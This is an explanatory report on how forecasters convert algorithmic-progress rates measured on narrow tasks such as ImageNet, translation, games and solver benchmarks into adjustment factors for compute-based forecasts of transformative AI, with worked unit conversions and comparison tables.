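# Adjustment factors from narrow AI benchmarks to general AI progress, and their effect on compute-based timelines

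## What does it mean to adjust a narrow forecast upward?

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose impact would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In several of the best-known forecasts of its arrival, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projects the year in which a company or government could afford that much. The projection includes a guess about how fast algorithms will improve, because a better algorithm reaches the same result with less computation and so brings the date closer. For years the cleanest data on this came from narrow tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories. Progress towards TAI might be slower or faster than progress on those tasks, so forecasters multiply the narrow figure by an adjustment factor, which they sometimes state and sometimes only imply.

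### The parts of a compute-timeline model

These forecasts are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the numbers are so large, forecasters mostly talk in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. In a compute-timeline model, TAI arrives in the year when affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the amount TAI requires.

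Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released online in 2023, is a compact example. It has two parts. The first is a requirements distribution, which is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train TAI with the algorithms of some base year. The model uses a distribution because nobody knows the number, even roughly. The second part is the growth of three quantities: the money someone will spend on a single training run, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

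Physical compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million and that a dollar bought roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and it enters the model as another multiplier. If a task that took 100 units of compute in the base year takes 10 today, each unit is now equivalent to ten base-year units, so a run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Algorithmic progress can instead be counted as a reduction in the training requirement, and the biggest training run then meets the requirement in the same year as under the first method. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,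 includes a diagram of this second method, in which the requirement falls as new ideas come along and the size of the biggest training run rises to meet it.

The three sources of growth multiply, so their rates in OOM per year add. If spending contributes 0.2 OOM a year, cheaper hardware 0.1 and better algorithms 0.2, effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, or a little over threefold. Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with different draws for the uncertain inputs, and the probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. The model also limits total future algorithmic progress. As the gains approach that limit, algorithmic progress slows toward zero, however fast it was at the start.

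Most of the argument about adjustment factors concerns one model of this kind, the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy released as a draft in 2020. Cotra based her distribution of compute requirements on six "anchors", including the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation that all of evolution performed. For the anchors she weighted most heavily, the medians in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a model must act before it receives useful feedback. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best-guess settings gave a probability of about 46% that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. Cotra's overall median for TAI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff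 Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI set their compute requirements by her method.

### Why forecasters borrow a rate from somewhere else

There are records of spending and chip prices, though some are patchy. Algorithmic progress is harder to observe, because measuring it means comparing an older and a newer training run that reach the same performance, and for TAI neither run exists. As Cotra noted in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length, no one has trained a transformative model, so no one can be working directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. Any reduction has to come through proxies, for instance when an idea that makes image classifiers or language models more efficient also helps a far more general system. She added that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other main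 component.

Existing general-purpose systems are also hard to measure. According to an essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, estimating software progress requires the training compute, capabilities and release date of every model in the data. Outsiders often don't know the training compute, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long series of measurements. The essay collects estimates for pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training a language model, and their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

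A narrow series, which records algorithmic progress on one well-defined task, avoids most of these difficulties. The standard example is image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target accuracy stays fixed, and researchers can retrain old and new programs and count the operations each one uses to reach it. In the ImageNet series that Cotra relied on (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the compute needed to match the 2012 result halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

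The forecaster has a fairly clean halving time for a narrow task, but she needs one for general AI progress. She estimates it by multiplying the narrow halving time by an adjustment factor. A factor of 1 means she expects general progress to match the narrow pace, and a factor above 1 means she expects it to be slower. No experiment measures the factor, and Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether to adjust at all and by how much.

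### One conversion in full

Authors quote rates of algorithmic progress in three different units, and a reader who wants to compare forecasts has to move between them. The halving time is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a fixed performance, so a shorter halving time means faster progress. The yearly multiple is the number of times less compute the same task needs after a year. The third unit, OOM per year, is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple. For a halving time of *h* months:

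yearly multiple = 2^(12/*h*)

OOM per year = (12/*h*) × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.61/*h*

With a halving time of 16 months, a year contains 12/16, or 0.75, of a halving. The yearly multiple is therefore 2^0.75, about 1.68, and the rate is 0.75 × 0.301, or 0.226 OOM a year. If a forecaster thinks that general progress is slower and chooses an adjustment factor of 1.7, the halving time becomes 16 × 1.7 = 27.2 months. A year then contains only 0.441 of a halving, so the yearly multiple falls to about 1.36 and the rate to 0.133 OOM a year.

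Some other values, for reference:

| Halving time (months) | OOM per year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.401 | 2.52× |
| 12 | 0.301 | 2.00× |
| 16 | 0.226 | 1.68× |
| 24 | 0.151 | 1.41× |
| 27.2 | 0.133 | 1.36× |
| 36 | 0.100 | 1.26× |

The difference between 1.68× and 1.36× compounds. Ten years at the unadjusted rate reduces the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 181, compared with about 21 at the adjusted rate.

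### Upward on the halving time, downward on the rate

"Upward" refers to the halving time. A longer halving time means slower progress and therefore a later date for TAI. This is easy to get backwards, because "adjust upward" can sound like assuming more progress. Cotra wrote that she took the narrow halving times as starting points and tried to "shade them upward". Astral Codex Ten's commentary on that passage describes the same step as rounding the rate of progress down.

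Comparing two forecasts can mislead when only one has been adjusted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) about progress on ImageNet. Hadshar's main analysis leaves their answers unadjusted, while Cotra's figures already include what Hadshar calls an "upwards adjustment factor". The superforecasters' answers imply a halving time of 1.6 years for 2024 to 2030, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years, so they appear to have expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. Hadshar thinks the difference in adjustment probably explains much of the gap.

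Some forecasters put the correction on the rate instead. Epoch AI's version is the domain transfer multiplier, which Epoch AI applies to the yearly rate in OOM. It is the reciprocal of the adjustment factor:

domain transfer multiplier = 1 / adjustment factor

An adjustment factor of 1.7 is thus a domain transfer multiplier of about 0.59, and 0.226 × 0.59 gives 0.133 OOM a year, the same result as before. A multiplier below 1 is pessimistic.

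The correction has to be applied to the OOM rate, not the yearly multiple. Epoch AI computes the algorithmic gain after *t* years, before the ceiling takes effect, as 10 raised to the power (*t* × the adjusted rate), so slowing progress by a factor of 1.7 means dividing the exponent by 1.7. Dividing the yearly multiple of 1.68 by 1.7 would instead give 0.99, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse every year.

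The factor can also be below 1. A forecaster who thinks general systems improve faster than image classifiers would use a factor below 1, which gives a shorter halving time and an earlier date. Cotra expected some of her readers to prefer this.

### Changing the speed and changing the distance

"General intelligence is harder than ImageNet" could mean that researchers make slower progress towards it or that reaching it takes more compute. An adjustment factor is the right tool for the first meaning, which concerns the rate of progress. The second calls for a level factor, a number that raises the compute or ability required without changing that rate.

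Cotra's model contains both kinds of adjustment. Her level factor adds one OOM to her central estimate of the human brain's computation, so she assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second). Cotra explains that the extra OOM reflects a judgement about how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed. It raises the initial compute requirement without changing how quickly that requirement falls afterwards.

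The two kinds of factor move a forecast date in different ways, as a rough example shows. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his lay summary of Cotra's work, Holden Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars at the time of writing, with AI budgets that might eventually grow to $1 trillion and beyond. With a budget of exactly $1 trillion, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would have to close a gap of six OOM. If algorithms had to close it alone, which is unrealistic, they would take about 27 years at 0.226 OOM a year. An adjustment factor of 1.7 slows the rate to 0.133 OOM a year and increases the wait to about 45 years. A tenfold level factor instead widens the gap to seven OOM, which increases the wait to about 31 years.

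If the original gap is doubled to twelve OOM, closing it takes about 53 years without any correction. The adjustment factor adds 37 years to that, compared with about 19 for the original gap. The level factor still adds four and a half years, because it is still one OOM at the same speed. An error in a rate factor therefore shifts the forecast date most when the forecast already puts TAI far away. The shift is smaller in a complete model, because spending and hardware also close part of the gap and do not slow down when the forecaster assumes slower algorithmic progress. The wait then grows by less than the full factor of 1.7.

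A factor's name can be misleading about whether it adjusts the pace of progress or the compute requirement. The "slowdown factor" in Epoch AI's model, which has a median of about 53, adjusts only the compute requirement. It is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from an expert's.

Davidson's work has a clearer case of a fixed distance. Open Philanthropy's report on his model uses "distance" for the extra effective compute that separates AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, from AI able to perform practically all of them. His best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is a factor of 10,000, or four OOM. The time needed to cover that distance depends on how fast effective compute grows, which he thought would probably be more than fivefold a year during that period, and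 possibly a hundredfold. Four OOM would take a little under six years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold.

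## How fast has progress been on the narrow tasks used as data?

The 16-month halving time in the examples above comes from a small experiment on image classifiers. Other researchers have measured algorithmic progress on the same images, on translation and games, and on mathematical problems that have little to do with machine learning. Their halving times range from under a month to about six years, so a forecaster's estimate before adjustment depends heavily on which measurement she chooses.

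### ImageNet, measured twice

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training compute 15 newer networks needed to match AlexNet, whose 2012 result on ImageNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. They trained most of the newer networks from scratch, with public code and standard settings, and counted the operations each network needed to reach that accuracy.

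The number of training operations is the product of the operations per photograph, the photographs in one pass through the training set, and the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The training set is the same size in both cases, so the number of operations fell by a factor of (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. That is about five and a half halvings over roughly seven years, or one every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16.

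The trend line has only six points because it includes only networks that set a new record for efficiency. Some of the others were less efficient than AlexNet by this measure. VGG-11, from 2014, needed about 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

The result also depends on details of the set-up. The standard training code cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on pass 31. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. They also note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

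Errors like these affect the halving time less than the total saving, because the halving time depends on the logarithm of the saving. A 30-fold saving over seven years gives a halving time of about 17 months. If the true saving were 22-fold or 88-fold, half or twice the measured 44-fold, the halving time would be about 19 or 13 months.

As a check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network (92.9% on the same measure). About four years later, EfficientNet matched that accuracy with a tenth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown give a halving time of 17 months, although a tenfold saving over exactly four years would give about 14.

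They thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of total progress in image classification. A series like theirs can only start once some system has reached the target, so it leaves out whatever algorithmic progress made AlexNet possible. It also leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips.

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time on ImageNet again and got about nine months. They retrained nothing. They assembled published results for 124 models, estimated the training compute behind each one, and fitted an equation in the style of a scaling law, which relates a model's performance to the compute and data that went into it. In their equation, leaving out the noise term,

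accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

where *C* stands for effective compute, *D* for effective data, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy here means the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is right. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Effective compute depends on the year as well as on physical compute:

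*C* = *a* + *b* × (year − 2012) + *c* × log(compute)

Halving the physical compute lowers *C* by *c* × log 2, and a year of better algorithms raises *C* by *b*. The halving time, after which algorithmic progress makes up for the lost compute, is therefore (*c*/*b*) × log 2 years. Erdil and Besiroglu's best estimates, *b* = 0.159 and *c* = 0.154, give 0.67 years, or about 8 months. They also refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data, which gave an average of 8.95 months and a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

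That interval is very wide and includes 16 months, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the width to their small dataset, most of which comes from later years. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate a changing one, and they warn that this is not evidence that the pace was constant. Their equation for effective data also has a yearly term, but they could not distinguish it from zero, so nearly all the progress they could detect came from using compute more efficiently.

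They offer two reasons why their figure is shorter than 16 months. One is that Hernandez and Brown set a low bar. If the bar is low, an old design can clear it with somewhat more compute, and a better algorithm looks like a modest saving. If the bar is high, the old design might need an absurd amount of compute, and the saving looks enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for several levels of accuracy:

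| Accuracy (first guess correct) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

These numbers are good evidence that the accuracy threshold matters, but something else must account for most of the gap. AlexNet scores about 63%, and at a 60% threshold Erdil and Besiroglu get a halving time of 7.7 months, already less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. Hernandez and Brown's own estimates also barely differ between their two thresholds, at 16 and 17 months. The halving time seems to become very sensitive to the threshold only near the best accuracy anyone has achieved.

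Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran old designs with modern code libraries, which Erdil and Besiroglu think made the old designs look better than they were. This effect is probably small, because a faster library mostly shortens the time an operation takes, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than time. Hernandez and Brown do mention a related problem, that their copy of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original.

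The choice of models may also matter. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed partly by automated search because they expected these to scale differently. EfficientNet, the last point in the older series, came from such a search.

### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown also estimated how quickly the compute needed for a few other tasks fell, mainly from published figures, and it fell much faster. For translation, they compared Seq2Seq, a 2014 model, with the Transformer, the 2017 design that later became standard for language models. Training Seq2Seq to translate English into French took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A full Transformer training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the model matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁹ / (0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61, in three years, halving every 6 months. When they compared the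 Transformer with GNMT, a stronger translation model than Seq2Seq, the compute needed fell ninefold in one year, halving every 4 months.

Progress was faster still in game-playing systems. AlphaZero matched the Go strength of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, about a year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 to the same skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, which is equivalent to halving the compute required every 25 days.

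Each of these rates comes from comparing just two systems, so none of them is a trend. In Go and Dota, a single research group was also improving on its own recent work, and Hernandez and Brown say that those two rates belong to "a different regime" from the ones for vision and translation. Part of the Dota saving isn't algorithmic, because the game's rules changed about every two weeks during the original ten months of training and the first system used some of its compute to adapt.

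Still, the average rate can be fast even if progress slows a lot after a very fast start. By their calculation, to beat the ImageNet rate over five years, Go would need only a further threefold reduction in compute, and Dota a further fivefold reduction. The translation figure is also close to later estimates for language models, for which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 6 to 8 months.

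### Older records from outside machine learning

Seven years is a short record for a forecast that spans decades, so Hernandez and Brown looked for a longer one in mixed integer programming. This is the problem of finding the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to put on a route. Companies have sold software for this since the late 1980s. Researchers can run old and new versions on the same machine to separate the gains from better algorithms from those due to better hardware.

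Robert Bixby, chief executive of the solver company Gurobi, measured solving times on 1,892 problems from universities and industry. The total time fell by a factor of about 500,000 over 21 years, which Hernandez and Brown calculate as halving every 13 months. Hardware improved about 1,500-fold in the same period.

The record is unusually long and smooth, but Hernandez and Brown list several weaknesses. Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains. He also stopped any search that reached 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, which makes the old solvers look faster than they were and so understates the progress. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with greater measured progress over those years, so this one is a poor guide to the average. The units also differ, since Bixby measured the time to solve a problem and the ImageNet series measures the compute to train a model.

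A later test found a much slower rate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe work by Koch and colleagues (2022), who ran new solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware to compare progress between 2001 and 2020. The algorithms became about 50 times faster for mixed integer programs and about 9 times faster for ordinary linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement. Averaged over 19 years, solving time halved every 40 months for the first and every six years for the second. The comparison is loose because the test problems differ from Bixby's, but a forecaster who used the 13-month figure would have been relying on the fastest years of a fast-moving field.

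Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, made the widest early survey of this kind of evidence, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She collected whatever records she could find, in whatever unit the people in each field used:

| Domain | What Grace tracked | What she found | Obstacle to a halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Time to solve logic problems in a regular competition | 5–15% better per year | Gains vary hugely between problems |
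| Game playing | Elo ratings in chess, handicap stones in Go | About 50 Elo points and one stone a year | Hardware improved too, and ratings are not amounts of compute |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 more digits a year | Nobody limited the computing time, which grew about ten-thousandfold |
| Physics simulations | Effective computing speed | Software contributed about as much as hardware | The examples come from a report promoting such simulations |
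| Operations research | Speed of solvers, scores on staff scheduling | Some mixed integer solvers doubled in speed each year | People noticed the problem because of its gains |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy in speech, language and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in most areas | Accuracy alone doesn't show the compute behind it |

Grace estimated that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Converting this to a halving time for compute requires further assumptions, and in chess the result depends heavily on them. Suppose that half of the 50 Elo points gained each year came from software. The equivalent in compute depends on how many points a program gains when its hardware doubles in speed, and Grace found conflicting values for that. At 30 points per doubling, 25 points a year is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 14 months. At 60 points,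 the figure common in chess forums, the halving time is 29 months. An older estimate of about 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed gives 37 months. Even the equal split between software and hardware is uncertain, since Adamczewski (2022) found that hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

The SAT competition is easier to convert because it records solving times on known machines. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. On average they took 35% less time after two years, which is a halving about every 39 months. Progress sped up over the period, with a halving time of about 58 months from 2007 to 2009 and about 19 months from 2009 to 2011. Newer machines in 2011 may explain a little of this acceleration, but Grace doubted they could explain most of it.

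Grace had a second set of SAT results, which a researcher in the field had picked to illustrate fast progress. The time to solve one of those problems fell from 40.66 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001, halving about every 8 months, on unrecorded hardware. Because of this kind of selection, Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective collections and recommended treating many of her figures as optimistic.

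Cotra chose not to examine Grace's results in detail because most of them predate the deep learning boom and she found them hard to translate into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought them consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. That range is one expert's judgment about a varied set of results. The chess conversions above fit it fairly well, and the SAT average falls just outside it. AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of the paper, cautions that machine learning in particular had sped up by 2017.

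All of these researchers studied problems on which somebody had tracked performance, which probably favours problems on which there was progress. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, instead used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They traced 113 "algorithm families", each made up of all the known methods for solving one problem. There were about eight methods per family, according to a digest of MIT's announcement, *How Fast do Algorithms Improve?* (2021).

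According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, around half of the families had improved little or not at all. Those that did improve typically matched or beat Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power), at least on problems of moderate size. Hernandez and Brown put Moore's law at 11-fold over seven years, which is a doubling every two years. A typical improving family therefore has a halving time of about 24 months or less, while many others have no meaningful halving time. In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Thompson says that algorithms become much more important than hardware once problems reach billions of data points.

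### The series in common units

The table below compares these measurements. An asterisk marks a halving time calculated for this report from a published gain and the period over which it happened.

| Series | Source | Period | Halving time (months) | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 16 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | about 4 years | 17 | 0.21 |
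| ImageNet, scaling-law estimate | Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012 | 9 (3.6 to 25.4) | 0.40 (1.02 to 0.14) |
| ImageNet, 88% accuracy | Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| Translation, Seq2Seq's level | Hernandez and Brown | 3 years | 6 | 0.60 |
| Translation, GNMT's level | Hernandez and Brown | 1 year | 4 | 0.90 |
| Go | Hernandez and Brown | 1 year | 4 | 0.90 |
| Dota 2 | Hernandez and Brown | 2 months | 0.8 | 4.4 |
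| Mixed integer programs, Bixby | Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | 13 | 0.28 |
| Mixed integer programs, Koch and colleagues | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2001–2020 | 40* | 0.09 |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2001–2020 | 72* | 0.05 |
| SAT competition | Grace | 2007–2011 | 39* | 0.09 |
| Grace's domains, Christiano's reading | Cotra | various | 13 to 36 | 0.28 to 0.10 |
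| Textbook algorithms that improved | Sherry and Thompson | various | 24 or less* | 0.15 or more |

Some rows are weaker evidence than others. The fastest values come from a two-month comparison in one game and from an accuracy close to the ceiling, so neither is a sound basis for projections over decades. Even without them, the halving times range from 4 to 72 months, an 18-fold difference. Most of these also cover only one period in one field, and the SAT and mixed integer results show how much the rate can change from one period to another.

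The halving time can depend as much on the level of performance as on the task. On ImageNet, raising the accuracy threshold from 60% to 88% shortens the halving time more than elevenfold. The level also matters for language models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend to each level of capability and finds an overall halving time of 2 or 2.9 months, depending on how the trends are combined.

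The two main ImageNet estimates present forecasters with the most awkward disagreement, because both are reasonable and describe the same task. Over ten years, a halving time of 9 months reduces the compute requirement about 10,000-fold, compared with 181-fold in the earlier 16-month example. The ratio between the two halving times is 1.8, slightly more than the adjustment factor of 1.7 in that example. A forecaster who starts from 9 months and applies that factor gets 15.3 months, nearly the same as one who starts from 16 months and makes no adjustment.

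## Is general progress slower or faster than progress on narrow tasks?

A forecaster who starts from a halving time measured on narrow tasks has to decide whether to lengthen it, shorten it or leave it alone. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra tentatively gave three reasons for lengthening it: large groups of researchers can optimise a narrow benchmark directly, progress on a transformative model that nobody has trained has to come through proxies, and such a model might require progress on several partly independent problems. Much of the relevant evidence is newer than her report.

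### Benchmarks that researchers aim at

When many groups compete on one test, some of the tricks they find work only on that test, so scores on it improve faster than performance on other tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same worry about language models, which developers can tune to score well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work. Its author guesses that this inflates estimates of progress only a little, because models do generalise to some extent, but can't quantify the effect.

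This problem affects the ImageNet series less than it appears to. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Few researchers were trying to reduce that compute, because most were competing for the highest accuracy. Much of the measured saving was therefore a by-product of other work, as savings on a transformative model would be.

Since 2020, developers of general models have also had a measure to optimise. They train language models to predict text, and can test almost any new idea by checking whether it improves the predictions. Predicting text well is still some way from transforming the economy, but the contrast between a benchmark that everyone optimises and a general ability that nobody can optimise is less sharp than it was.

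### Progress through proxies

The effect of relying on proxies depends on how much of a gain on one task carries over to another. If a fixed share *s* of the narrow gain, measured in OOM, carries over to general systems, the general rate of progress is *s* times the narrow rate and the adjustment factor is 1/*s*. Using a factor of 1.7 means assuming that about 59% of the gain carries over. If the whole gain carries over after a fixed delay, general systems trail narrow ones by a constant number of years, but the halving time is the same.

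Some ideas have transferred very well and others poorly. The Transformer spread from translation to general-purpose language models. Smaller ideas can fail to transfer even between two designs for the same task. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) points out that Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights, saves compute with Transformers. Most of the best LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced in language modelling, used other rules.

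Training data can be even more specific to a task. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han suspect that the specialised material did little to help with questions in ordinary web prose, and they expect that coding tests would give very different results. Broader training data came with lower scores on this narrow set of tests, so when skills transfer imperfectly, narrow tests can understate general progress as well as overstate it.

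### Several abilities at once

Cotra gave vision, language and motor control as examples of partly independent problems. If a transformative model needs all of them, the total compute requirement falls at a rate that depends on all three, and the part that falls slowest makes up a growing share of the total.

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the model has two components that initially need equal amounts of compute. The requirement for one halves every 16 months, as on ImageNet, and the requirement for the other halves every 36 months, the slow end of Christiano's range for Grace's domains. After *t* months, the share of the original compute still needed is

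remaining share = ½ × 2^(−*t*/16) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/36)

and the average halving time up to that point is *t* / log₂(1/remaining share).

| Time elapsed | Fast component, % of its start | Slow component, % of its start | Total, % of start | Average halving time (months) | Factor against the 16-month series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 6 years | 4.4 | 25 | 15 | 26 | 1.6 |
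| 12 years | 0.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 29 | 1.8 |
| Limit | – | – | – | 36 | 2.25 |

The factor rises because the slow component makes up 70% of the remaining requirement after three years and 97% after twelve. As that share approaches 100%, the factor approaches 36/16, or 2.25. A constant adjustment factor can only approximate this rise, so a forecaster who picks 1.6 because it suits a six-year forecast will be a little too pessimistic about the next few years and too optimistic about a date several decades away.

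The factor also depends on each component's starting share of the compute. If the fast component starts with 90%, the factor is only 1.1 after three years and 1.3 after twelve, although the limit is the same. Nobody knows the shares for a real transformative model, or how many components it would have.

The illustration keeps both speeds fixed, but researchers respond to bottlenecks. Once the slow component accounts for most of the compute, savings on it become more valuable, and people should move to work on it. The illustration also assumes that no idea helps both components, whereas Cotra wrote only of *partially* independent problems. The more ideas the components share, the closer their halving times should be and the smaller the factor.

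### Do different abilities improve together?

One way to check how much different tasks have in common is to see whether models that are good at one tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank in coding typically predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

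Statistical methods that look for a few common factors behind many scores support the same conclusion. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79% for a set of recent leading models. However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reported an average correlation of 0.56 and needed three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, though a correlation in that analysis could be based on as few as five models.

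All this is evidence against treating the tasks as wholly separate problems, but it is weaker than the high numbers make it seem. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, and the second model's better performance on everything can be explained without a theory of general ability. Differences in model size have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest of the three factors in the 2023 study had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a model.

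Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also offers two explanations for a common factor. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In Epoch AI's data, the common component accounts for about half the variation, and a weaker second component separates models that are good at agentic tasks (long tasks in which the model takes actions with software) from models that are good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominate the agentic end. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make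 its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence for it.

If the contingent explanation is right, Cotra's worry about separate sub-problems still applies, although a rich enough developer can hide it by working on all the sub-problems.

More basically, correlations are limited evidence about an adjustment factor because they don't measure how fast performance improves. If each new model beats the previous one on both of two tests, the rank correlation between the tests is exactly 1. But the compute needed for a fixed score could still halve every 16 months on one test and every 36 months on the other, as in the illustration above, which would give a factor of 2.25. The choice of tests also matters. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for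 AI models, which breaks the assumption of a single scale of difficulty. A transformative system might have to do many tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI models.

### Harder levels have more room left

General progress may be faster than progress on narrow tasks. Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target on which researchers had already made the easy gains, whereas the frontier of AI is hard and leaves plenty of room to improve. If so, the reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet would understate progress at the frontier.

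According to Astral Codex Ten, the pace of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet estimates, nearly all of that range comes from the 88% threshold, which is about the highest any model had reached without additional training data.

An old method may be unable to reach accuracy near the ceiling with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the compute saving is undefined or, informally, infinite. A very short halving time near the ceiling mostly reflects the old method's failure and poorly predicts how fast compute requirements will fall afterwards. The rest of the range, from 60% to 84% accuracy, supports a modest adjustment, to about 0.7 of the original halving time.

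### Savings that grow with scale

Some innovations save a larger share of the compute in bigger training runs. ImageNet networks trained to AlexNet's accuracy are small, and a transformative model would presumably be very large, so the narrow series could understate progress for this reason too.

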